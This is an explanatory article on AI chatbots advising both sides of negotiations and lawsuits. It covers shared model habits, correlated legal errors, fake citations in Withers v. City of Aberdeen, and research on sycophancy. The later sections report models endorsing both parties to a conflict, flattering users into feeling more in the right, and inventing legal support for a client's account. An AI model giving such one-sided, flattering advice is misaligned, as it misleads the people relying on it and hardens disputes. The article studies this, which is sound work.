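# AI Advisors on Both Sides of a Negotiation or Dispute

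## The settings and the basic terms of bargaining

Negotiators have long had help from lawyers, brokers, estate agents and union representatives. Large language models, programs that write text in reply to text, now do some of the same work for anyone with a phone. A woman selling a van can ask ChatGPT what price to open with, and a man going through a divorce can ask whether his wife's offer is fair. The other side can ask too, and because a few companies supply most of the popular chatbots, both sides may well be consulting the same one.

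The *client* is the person or organization that an AI helps (economists say "principal"), and the *counterpart* is the party on the other side. When both have AI help, issues arise that don't arise when only one does. Two advisors built on the same model may reason alike, and one company's product may serve both opponents at once. The advantage one party gets from good advice may disappear when the other party is also well advised, or it may survive because one side has a better model or writes better instructions.

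### Where people already use AI help

Private bargaining covers the deals people make between themselves, such as a sale, a salary or most of the terms of a divorce. In Washingtonian's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce*, from December 2025, the attorney Jill Seiferth described clients who run draft messages to a former spouse through ChatGPT before sending them, often to make them less inflammatory. Clients of another attorney, Sanford Ain, have told the chatbot their bank balance and properties and asked what a good settlement would be.

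Some divorces probably have AI on both sides already. Cordell & Cordell's *Five Ways AI, Social Media and Crypto, are Dramatically Changing Family Law* (2026) reports a survey of 133 of the law firm's own attorneys. Four in five had received AI-generated letters, draft pleadings or strategy suggestions from clients, and 59.4% had received documents from the opposing party or its counsel, including settlement and mediation briefs, that they suspected an AI had written. However, only 18% received such material from clients frequently or very frequently, the 59.4% figure is based on suspicion, and the firm sells human advice that competes with chatbots.

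Parties to a lawsuit also bargain, since they can settle before judgment, but a court will decide the case if they don't. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports on a November 2026 hearing in an employment case in East St. Louis, Illinois, where the plaintiff's lawyer consulted a chatbot on his phone to answer nearly all of the judge's questions. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court". She imposed no sanction but barred the practice from her courtroom. The lawyer maintains that he used AI responsibly.

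Litigants consult chatbots too. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say the habit is now everywhere among their clients and makes cases harder to settle. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, only 6% of people in Britain who used AI for a legal problem relied on it alone, so most of these advisors compete with other sources of advice.

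In procurement, where organizations buy from suppliers, the AI often negotiates by itself. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, explains that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because paying human buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. By 2022 Walmart had given the job to a chatbot from Pactum. The chatbot handles smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses rather than goods it sells, and closes deals in days instead of weeks, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Pactum itself put the average saving at 3%. Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (July 2026).

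Walmart's chatbot bargained with human suppliers, but suppliers elsewhere have begun to use software of their own. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, counted 74 events in December 2025 in which a supplier's automated bidder met a buyer's automated agent on the platform of his company, Keelvar, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's total. Holland has a commercial interest in the product, and the supplier programs apply pricing rules that the supplier wrote in advance, so they are closer to an automatic price list than to a chatbot that haggles. Still, automation on both sides of procurement is already in ordinary commercial use.

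### A van for sale

Suppose a woman is selling a used van. A dealer has offered her $8,000, so she will accept no less than that from a private buyer. The buyer has found an equally good van elsewhere for $11,000, so he will pay up to that much for hers. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away. Normally each side knows only its own.

Any price between $8,000 and $11,000 leaves both the seller and the buyer better off than no deal. At $9,000, the seller gets $1,000 more than the dealer would pay, and the buyer saves $2,000 against the other van. At $10,500, the seller gains $2,500 and the buyer gains $500. The total gain, called the *surplus*, is $3,000 in both cases. For any price P, the seller gains P − 8,000 and the buyer gains 11,000 − P, which add up to 3,000. Haggling over the price therefore divides the surplus but cannot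 change its size. This kind of bargaining is called *distributive*.

The talks can still fail. If the seller holds out for $11,500 because she thinks the buyer is bluffing, he will leave, and between them they lose $3,000. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*. An impasse is sometimes the right outcome. If the other van had cost $7,500, no price would have suited both parties.

The delivery date also affects the surplus. The figures so far assume that the seller hands over the van in four weeks, when her new one arrives. The buyer has a job starting on Monday, and getting the van today would save him $800 in rental fees. Handing it over today would cost the seller $300, because she would need to rent a van for a few days. With immediate delivery, he would pay up to $11,800 and she would accept no less than $8,300, so the surplus grows to $3,500.

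| Price | Delivery | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | In four weeks | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $9,500 | In four weeks | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| $9,500 | Today | $1,200 | $2,300 | $3,500 |
| $10,050 | Today | $1,750 | $1,750 | $3,500 |

A seller who has already secured $9,500 with late delivery would refuse to deliver earlier for nothing, because doing so would cost her $300. If the buyer adds $550 to the price in return, both come out $250 ahead. Bargaining is *integrative* when the parties can enlarge the surplus by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Researchers use both distributive and integrative bargaining. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over the price of a chair (distributive) and over the terms of a lease and of a job (both integrative).

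The two parties are unlikely to find the better deal unless one of them mentions that the date matters. But a buyer who admits that he needs the van by Monday also tells the seller that he is in a hurry. An AI helping him has to handle the same dilemma.

Reservation prices can also be less certain than in the van example, where the seller has a firm offer from a dealer. In a lawsuit, the alternative to a deal is a trial, so each party's reservation price depends on a guess about what the court would award and what reaching a verdict would cost. Advice can change that guess, and therefore the reservation price.

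### What the AI may do for its client

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI help by who proposes a move and who decides on it. An *advisor* proposes a move and the client decides. For example, the van's buyer asks what to offer, the AI recommends $9,200 and gives a reason, and he can send that figure, change it or ignore it. Most people use a chatbot this way.

With a *coach*, the order is reversed. The buyer drafts an offer, the AI comments on it, and the buyer decides whether to revise it. Seiferth's clients use ChatGPT this way when they check messages before sending them to their former spouses.

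A *delegate* makes offers and accepts deals for the client without approval at each step. Walmart's chatbot is a delegate, and consumers can get something similar in the agent modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. A *neutral* is a person or an AI that openly serves both sides and represents neither, as a mediator does.

The line between an advisor and a delegate depends partly on the client's conduct, because a client who passes on everything an advisor recommends in effect has a delegate. The lawyer in Illinois formally had an advisor, since he could have rejected any of the answers that appeared on his phone, but by the judge's account he didn't take the time to verify the answers.

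### One model, two conversations

A language model works on one running text. It computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The text contains all the information the model has about a particular negotiation: the instructions of the company that built the product, the client's own instructions ("help me buy this van, and don't go above $11,000"), any documents, and whatever the counterpart has written. Markers in the text show which part came from whom, and developers train models to give a client's instructions more weight than a stranger's message. But this training creates a tendency rather than a strict rule, so the wording of a counterpart's message can still affect what the AI does next.

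A model's training is stored in a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a company can run the same weights for all its users. The running text belongs to one conversation. When the buyer types "$11,000" into his chat, the figure enters his text and not the seller's, even if both are using the same product. Their advisors then have the same learned tendencies, but each has only one side's account of the deal. Details in that account can affect the advice in unwelcome ways. Broderick (2026), in *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*, reported on research suggesting that a user's gender could change it.

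One side's separate conversations with an AI advisor can be disclosed to the other side. The attorney Cheryl New told Washingtonian about a custody case in which the opposing party had printed out their exchanges with ChatGPT. New obtained the printouts through discovery, in which litigants must hand over evidence, and used them to argue that the other side's cooperative tone was a sham.

When both sides have AI help, their advisors (or delegates) may be a *same-model pair*, which run on one underlying model but have separate conversations and instructions. They may instead run on similar models, which come from different companies or generations but are about equally capable, or on unequal models, perhaps because one client pays for a stronger version. In other cases only one side has AI help, as when Walmart's chatbot negotiates with a human supplier. Parties often can't tell which of these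 situations they are in, because neither can see what the other is using.

Two sides can use the same model and still get unequal help from it. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the differences between winners and losers came from the instructions or from luck.

### What experiments on delegates can show about advisors

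Most experiments in this field test delegates, largely for practical reasons. Two programs can bargain with each other thousands of times overnight, while researchers studying advisors have to recruit people, pay them and wait for them to decide. The competition on GPT-4o-mini produced about 120,000 negotiations in its first published version and more than 180,000 in the later version Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The study by Zhu and colleagues, which tested advisors and coaches on people, had 243 participants.

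Findings about the moves a model generates as a delegate should carry over reasonably well to advisors, because an advisor and a delegate that run on the same model, with the same instructions and facts, draw on the same learned tendencies. If the delegate opens too low or overlooks a trade on the delivery date, the advisor will probably recommend the same mistake.

Final prices, rates of impasse and the size of the surplus carry over much less well, because the client decides whether to follow an advisor's recommendation. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, between 28% and 38% of participants, depending on the role, never used the AI for a proposal, and those who had an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored its recommendations. A client can also stop a mistake. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a delegate that bought an iPhone for $900 when its client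 had hoped to spend $500. An advisor could have recommended that purchase, but the client would have had to agree to it.

Counterparts may also treat an AI delegate differently from a person with an AI advisor. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based program, and the people making offers were less generous to the program. Someone bargaining with an advised person still faces a human and may never learn about the advisor, so there is little reason to expect their offers to be less generous in the same way.

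Advisors can also influence a party's reservation price, which the usual delegate experiment can't detect because researchers typically give the delegate that price in its instructions. Ain's divorce clients, by contrast, were asking ChatGPT to help them decide what to settle for. If an advisor convinces the van's seller that she should take no less than $12,000, she and this buyer have no surplus to divide, even before either makes an offer.

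## What two advisors running on the same model share

Two advisors running on the same model have the same weights, so they share the same knowledge, including its gaps and mistakes. They also share habits, such as how far below an asking price to open or which argument to put first. Only their instructions, documents and private facts differ.

The two advisors' answers can also differ by chance. The software draws each word at random, favoring the more likely ones, so the same model can answer the same question differently. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software draws an unlikely word.

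Two parties can't always tell from product names whether they are using the same model. Two legal research tools with different names may run on the same model with different instructions and databases added, and two people who both use ChatGPT may be using different versions of it.

Suppose the van's seller and buyer ask their advisors, in separate chats, what a fair price would be, and both advisors answer $9,500. The advisors haven't communicated, because no information has passed between the chats. They would have communicated if, for example, the buyer's limit of $11,000 had reached the seller's advisor. They haven't cooperated either, because neither has given up part of its client's gain to help the other side or the pair as a whole. But similarity between advisors can have some of the same effects as communication, which is why economists have experimented with copies of one model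 setting prices for rival sellers.

### How alike the answers are

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity with simple questions. It asked 301 people and 16 models for one answer on each of 12 topics, such as a city, a color, a flower or a positive number. In the *picking* task, any valid answer would do. In the *coordination* task, participants earned a reward only if an unseen partner gave the same answer, and in the *divergence* task only if the partner gave a different one. People were paired with people and models with other models, and partners could not exchange messages. The people could earn a dollar, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward.

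The researchers ran each question 50 times per model and task, and calculated how often two randomly chosen answers matched. For example, if a model names Paris 70% of the time and Tokyo 30%, two of its answers have a 58% chance of matching (0.7² + 0.3²).

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
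| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of one model matched about four times as often as people did, even when they had nothing to gain from matching. The rate for copies ranged from 28% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma3-27B. Pairs of different models matched 36% of the time, less often than copies but still far more often than two people did. A client who switches to another company's chatbot to get different advice from the counterpart's will therefore probably get less of a difference than he hoped for.

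Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the picking task *primary* monoculture. They call the models' response to rewards *strategic* monoculture: the models matched more often when matching was rewarded and less often when it wasn't. On the question about numbers, 1 made up 79% of the models' answers in the coordination task, against 6% in the picking task. The models couldn't agree on 1 beforehand, but it was the answer that another model could be expected to choose too.

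The models did much worse at differing. Copies matched 27% of the time in the divergence task, even though they got no reward when they matched. Differing is hard for identical players because if they reason identically, they will give the same answer. If each decides that Paris is too obvious and an obscure city would be safer, both are likely to think of the same obscure city. To avoid this, the players need either some difference between them or a way to choose at random. The models' written reasoning dealt largely with finding obscure answers, which showed that most of them had the right idea. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the match rate by only two percentage points.

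Randomness helped more. When each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the ordinary divergence task. Raising the temperature also reduced matches, but it reduced them in the coordination task too, where matching was the goal. Negotiators can run into the same problem when their best move is the opposite of their counterpart's, such as when holding out works only if the other side is willing to give way.

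Unlike advisors to a buyer and a seller, the players in tasks such as naming a city had no private facts or conflicting interests, and both got the same instructions. Giving the models different personas was enough to make their answers less alike. Ballestero and colleagues also cite a bargaining study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found no evidence that AI-mediated deals were more uniform than deals between people. The 58% is therefore best read as applying to questions that both parties would ask in nearly the same words, such as what a van of a certain age and mileage is worth. Advice on what to offer is likely to differ more.

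### Asking the model to play the other side

If both sides' advisors have the same habits, one party might try to predict the other's advice by posing as the other party to the same model. The van's buyer could open a new chat, describe the van as a seller would, and ask what price to open with. Asking several times would help him find the model's more common answer. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a single trial would match the seller's advice 58% of the time, while predicting the more common answer would be right 70% of the time.

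This should work best for what comes from the model's training, such as the usual opening price, the standard arguments about mileage and service history, and perhaps the point at which the model suggests splitting the difference. It can't uncover the dealer's $8,000 offer or that the seller's new van arrives in four weeks, because those facts appear only in the seller's conversation. If the buyer asks for the seller's reservation price, the model will probably give him a plausible number, but it will be a guess about sellers in general that he could easily mistake for information about this one.

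The prediction also fails if the seller uses another model, gives hers unusual instructions or ignores what it recommends, as many participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues did. A seller who suspects the buyer of making such predictions can make herself harder to predict by listing several acceptable openings and rolling a die to choose one. Asking her advisor for an "unexpected" opening may not be enough, because copies of a model often chose the same supposedly unexpected answer.

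Even a perfect prediction is only useful to someone who can act on it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with delegates negotiating over a car. Both delegates ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. A deal covered ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty, and each side privately cared about some more than others. In some negotiations, one or both delegates also received a ranked list of the counterpart's priorities, far better information than role-play could provide.

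The researchers scored each side's deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal for that side) and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

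When only the seller had the list, the *buyer* did better. The buyer's gain is too large to be due to chance, but the seller's loss might be due to chance. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

The delegates had understood the list. When Cosentino and colleagues checked the beliefs in the delegates' written reasoning, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of a negotiation. Even delegates without a list did better than chance, because they could infer something from the other side's offers.

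The delegates often made concessions without asking for anything in return. A seller's delegate with information about the buyer's preferences tended to move toward them, and usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got a final price within $1,000 of the price they got when the buyer conceded instead. The researchers then required both delegates to name a concession and a demand before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed delegates the impasse rate rose from 13% to 20%.

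Buyers' delegates behaved quite differently from sellers', although both sides ran on the same model. The buyers' delegates tended to hold back on the terms they thought the seller cared about. The role given in the instructions evidently matters a lot, so the van's buyer can't predict the seller's advisor from how his own behaves and has to ask the model to play a seller.

He might also get the most from predicting the opening price. In the 123 sedan negotiations that ended in a deal, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final one, while the weight each side placed on price predicted it only weakly. This suggests that a party who knows the usual opening should consider naming a figure first. But the researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so the result doesn't prove that a higher opening causes a higher final price.

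These results are about delegates, and a person who receives the same information from an advisor may use it better. The buyer could learn from his advisor that early delivery matters little to the seller, and offer a higher price in exchange for it. Newer models may also be better than Qwen3 at making such trades.

### Why courts need the two sides to make different mistakes

Under adversarial procedure, a judge relies heavily on each side to find the flaws in the other's case. If the plaintiff's lawyer misreads a statute, the defendant's lawyer has a strong incentive to point it out. This safeguard depends on the two sides not making the same mistakes. If both lawyers consult advisors that misread the statute in the same way, the plaintiff's brief will contain the mistake and the defendant's advisor will not catch it.

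Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models check the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the first and the second model wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

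Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the two accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. This rate is highest, at 5%, when the first model accepts every false claim the second accepts. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors.

Tests of 15 models with downloadable weights used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

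The formula shows why a lower correlation may help so little. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of joint errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the share from 2.9% to 1.3%. A court that wants fewer undetected mistakes may therefore benefit more if both sides have accurate advisors than if they have different ones.

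However, better models may also be more alike in the mistakes they still make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

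Similar evidence comes from law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models close in ability tended to answer more alike than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two litigants who buy leading models from different companies may therefore have advisors that make many of the same mistakes.

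Manrique and colleagues also found that a majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. They conclude that consensus doesn't make answers reliable. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and a court doesn't decide by majority vote. If one side's advisor gets the law right and the other's gets it wrong, the lawyers will argue about it and the judge can look it up. Such a disagreement is more likely when the two advisors run on different models than when they run on the same one.

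In all of these experiments, every model received the same neutral question. A litigant, by contrast, will ask its advisor to find fault with the other side's brief. That instruction could lead the advisor to question a claim it would otherwise accept, but the experiments don't measure how often. A lawyer can also catch some errors without a second opinion, for example by checking in a database whether a cited case exists.

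Shared omissions are harder to catch because neither brief contains anything to check. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that if legal institutions all adopt one system, they may all overlook the same crucial detail or emerging legal trend, even if that system is more accurate than the alternatives. Two opposing lawyers with the same advisor face a similar risk if both consider only what it proposes.

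Above the Law's *Dead Lawyering Theory* (2026) goes further, arguing that when models argue against each other, perhaps on the same system, no real adversarial conflict takes place. That is too strong, because the two sides still have different facts and instructions and opposite interests. Cosentino's buyers and sellers also show that one model can behave quite differently in opposing roles. The danger is greatest where the answer comes from the model's training and neither lawyer checks it.

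### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

In a federal case in Mississippi, both sides' checks failed at once. Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees, and in late 2025 lawyers for both parties filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock described the events in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (June 8, 2026).

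The court discovered the errors when it couldn't find some of the authorities cited in the briefs, and on December 10, 2025 it ordered all four lawyers to explain themselves. All four said that they first learned of the invented cases in their own filings from that order. The City's filings contained four such cases and Withers's brief contained two. Withers's brief replied to a City memorandum that relied on one of the City's four invented cases, but nothing in Aycock's account suggests that Withers's lawyers had noticed.

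The two sides appear to have used different tools. Kathleen Wilson, who wrote Withers's brief, used a drafting program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, who wrote the City's, used legal research software that her firm had acquired from a developer in Houston. The order doesn't identify the model behind either product, so it doesn't show whether both ran on the same one. It therefore doesn't confirm the lawyer Rob Freund's suggestion, in 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*, that two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT, "or whatever LLM", to argue against itself.

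None of the six invented cases appears on both sides' lists either, so the two models didn't give the same wrong answer. But nobody on either side checked the citations. Williams's firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify the software's output, and she ignored it. Each side's local counsel, who didn't use AI, let their signatures go on briefs whose citations they hadn't reviewed. Williams also pointed out that the legal propositions in her filings were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another court that had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

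Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred Wilson and Williams from appearing in the district for two years. She had already canceled the trial scheduled for March 2026. She gave Withers and the City, whom she didn't accuse of wrongdoing, 60 days to find new lawyers. Wilson told the Mississippi Free Press that she expected the Louisiana and Mississippi bar associations to review the matter, and that she thought this was fair (*AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, 2026).

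In the best-known earlier case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca*, the other side did notice. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six nonexistent opinions, which both opposing counsel and the court challenged. The comparison fits the argument about independent errors, since only one side in *Mata* had filed invented cases. But two cases prove little, and a careful lawyer in Aberdeen could have found the other side's fake citations with any legal database, whatever AI tool either side used.

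Invented citations are also the easiest of these failures to discover. *Force Multiplier?*, by Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, argues that such citations don't capture the deeper risk that AI poses to the legal system. If both briefs had overlooked the same real precedent, the court would have found nothing unusual when it searched for the cited cases.

The parties also cannot count on the judge to catch what they miss. According to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*, the region's federal appeals court removed another Mississippi judge from a case because his careless use of AI had filled his own orders with fabrications.

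## Advice that favors whoever asks, and its effect on settlement

Opposing advisors can also make opposite mistakes, each favoring its own client. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or validate its user when the facts don't warrant it. In a divorce, a sycophantic model might tell the husband that he deserves the house and, in another conversation, tell the wife that she does. Each spouse may then believe that an impartial source has backed their claim.

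An advisor's job includes some partiality. A good lawyer argues the client's side in court but tells the client frankly in private how strong the case is. Sycophancy is harmful when it inflates that private estimate, because the client uses it to decide what to settle for.

### The same conflict told from both sides

If a model clears a woman of blame for insulting her daughter, it may be sycophantic, or its training may have given it more lenient standards than most people have. To separate the two explanations, researchers describe the same conflict to the model in two separate conversations, once from each party's point of view. The model fails the test if it clears both parties.

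Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced this paired test in *ELEPHANT*. They collected 1,591 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. Readers had cleared the writer in all of these posts. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the viewpoint of the other person, the one at fault. The model under test had to give each version a verdict of at fault or not at fault.

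In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has called her young and stupid. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both. The 11 models failed on an average of 48% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest failure rate, 15%, and a small Llama model had the highest, 68%. GPT-5 failed on 22%.

A model can pass this test and still give one-sided advice. When the models could answer at length, they accepted each party's framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81%, even though its one-word verdicts were fairly consistent. People preparing for a negotiation usually want help rather than a verdict, so the longer answers are probably closer to what they receive.

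Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the paired test on four newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They also compared two ways of reaching each model. Most people use a company's app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and other features. Developers usually connect their software directly to the model through programming access. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

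| Model | Through the app | Through programming access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

A model that chose each verdict by tossing a coin would clear both parties in 25% of pairs. Three of the four apps did so more often than that. The three American models cleared both parties about twice as often in the app as through programming access, while DeepSeek did so far more often through programming access. Klem and Peters ran every pair through the apps three times, and the three runs agreed on 91% of pairs, so these differences weren't due to chance.

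The study's design can't show what causes the differences. Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their apps to sound warm and supportive, which encourages agreement with the user. Their cultural explanation for DeepSeek is more speculative. A litigant who uses ChatGPT's app and a lawyer whose software connects to the same model may not get equally candid advice. Most published tests also use programming access, so for many products they may understate how much the public's apps agree with them.

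In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the paired test's rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite omits what the second person did wrong, clearing both parties may be the right answer. Counting only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Klem and Peters used the same collection, so their rates are probably somewhat too high as well. The gaps between app and programming access are more trustworthy because both were tested on the same stories.

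It is also unclear whether the models favor their user or rely on the only account they have. *ELEPHANT* also tested the posts rewritten in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. GPT-4o's failure rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and that of the largest Llama model rose from 67% to 68%. The one-sided story seems to matter more than who tells it, so a party who pretends to be asking for a friend may get nearly the same verdict.

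### What flattery does to a person in a dispute

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had described on Reddit, where readers had faulted the writer. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions in the imagined conflict.

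The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. According to an earlier account of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

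Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right their behavior had been. They used the same scale to rate three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three ratings into one score. The table gives the average after flattery minus the average after criticism.

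| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, people who received flattery felt about 25% more in the right than people who received criticism, and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because participants had no prior opinion to defend. When participants in those experiments wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

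Participants didn't seem to recognize the flattery. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and participants on average trusted it more than the critical one. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgment. The flattering replies also discussed the other person's perspective less often. A negotiator needs that perspective to work out what the counterpart might accept.

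The preference for flattery probably helps explain why models are sycophantic, because developers train models partly on people's choices between two answers. *ELEPHANT* examined such choices for requests for advice and found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training repeats it over a very large number of examples.

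The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences in the table are between a flattering chatbot and a critical one. A neutral condition is hard to create because, as the researchers found, people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the 1.04 points may come from the critical chatbot lowering people's confidence. A candid advisor would sometimes endorse the user and sometimes not, so replacing a flatterer with one would probably make less difference than the table shows. The experiments also measured intentions, and only one party to each conflict took part. They show that flattery makes a person more certain and less conciliatory, but not how often a negotiation fails as a result.

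### Sycophancy about legal claims

In a lawsuit, unlike a quarrel on Reddit, statutes and precedents limit what an advisor can plausibly tell a client. Those limits might make legal advice more candid, but a model can also use its legal knowledge to support a bad claim.

*DLawBench* (2026) tested models as lawyers in client consultations and compared their advice with the court record of the case. The models showed a kind of sycophancy that is harder to spot than open agreement. They started their analysis from the client's account and interests, then found or invented legal support for them. The client sees statutes and reasoning, and has little way to tell that the model did not question the facts it was given.

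Advice that favors whoever asks could encourage people to bring weak cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines the surge in federal civil suits by Americans who represent themselves. AI can add citations to a complaint and make it look more formal without improving the underlying claim, but federal courts look mainly for a plausible account of the facts. The paper suggests sycophancy as one possible reason for weak filings, since a model that validates a marginal claim may make suing feel justified. It doesn't measure this effect, and easier drafting could increase weak filings even if no model were sycophantic.

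### When a lawsuit fails to settle

A standard condition in law and economics connects such overconfidence to impasse. Suppose a court will award the stake S if the plaintiff wins and nothing otherwise. The plaintiff estimates their own chance of winning at p, and the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at d. A trial would cost the plaintiff C₁ and the defendant C₂, and each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States.

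The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in pS − C₁ and should refuse any smaller settlement. The defendant expects a trial to cost dS + C₂ and should refuse to pay more than that. These are the two reservation prices. A settlement is possible if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum:

pS − C₁ ≤ dS + C₂.

Moving the estimates to one side and the costs to the other gives

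(p − d)S ≤ C₁ + C₂.

A suit fails to settle when the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the combined costs of trial. For a $100,000 claim with trial costs of $15,000 on each side, the gap would have to exceed 30 percentage points.

| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Room for a deal |
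|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $35,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 |
| 60% | 40% | $45,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| 65% | 35% | $50,000 | $50,000 | One price only |
| 70% | 30% | $55,000 | $45,000 | None |
| 70% | 50% | $55,000 | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | 80% | $65,000 | $95,000 | $30,000 |

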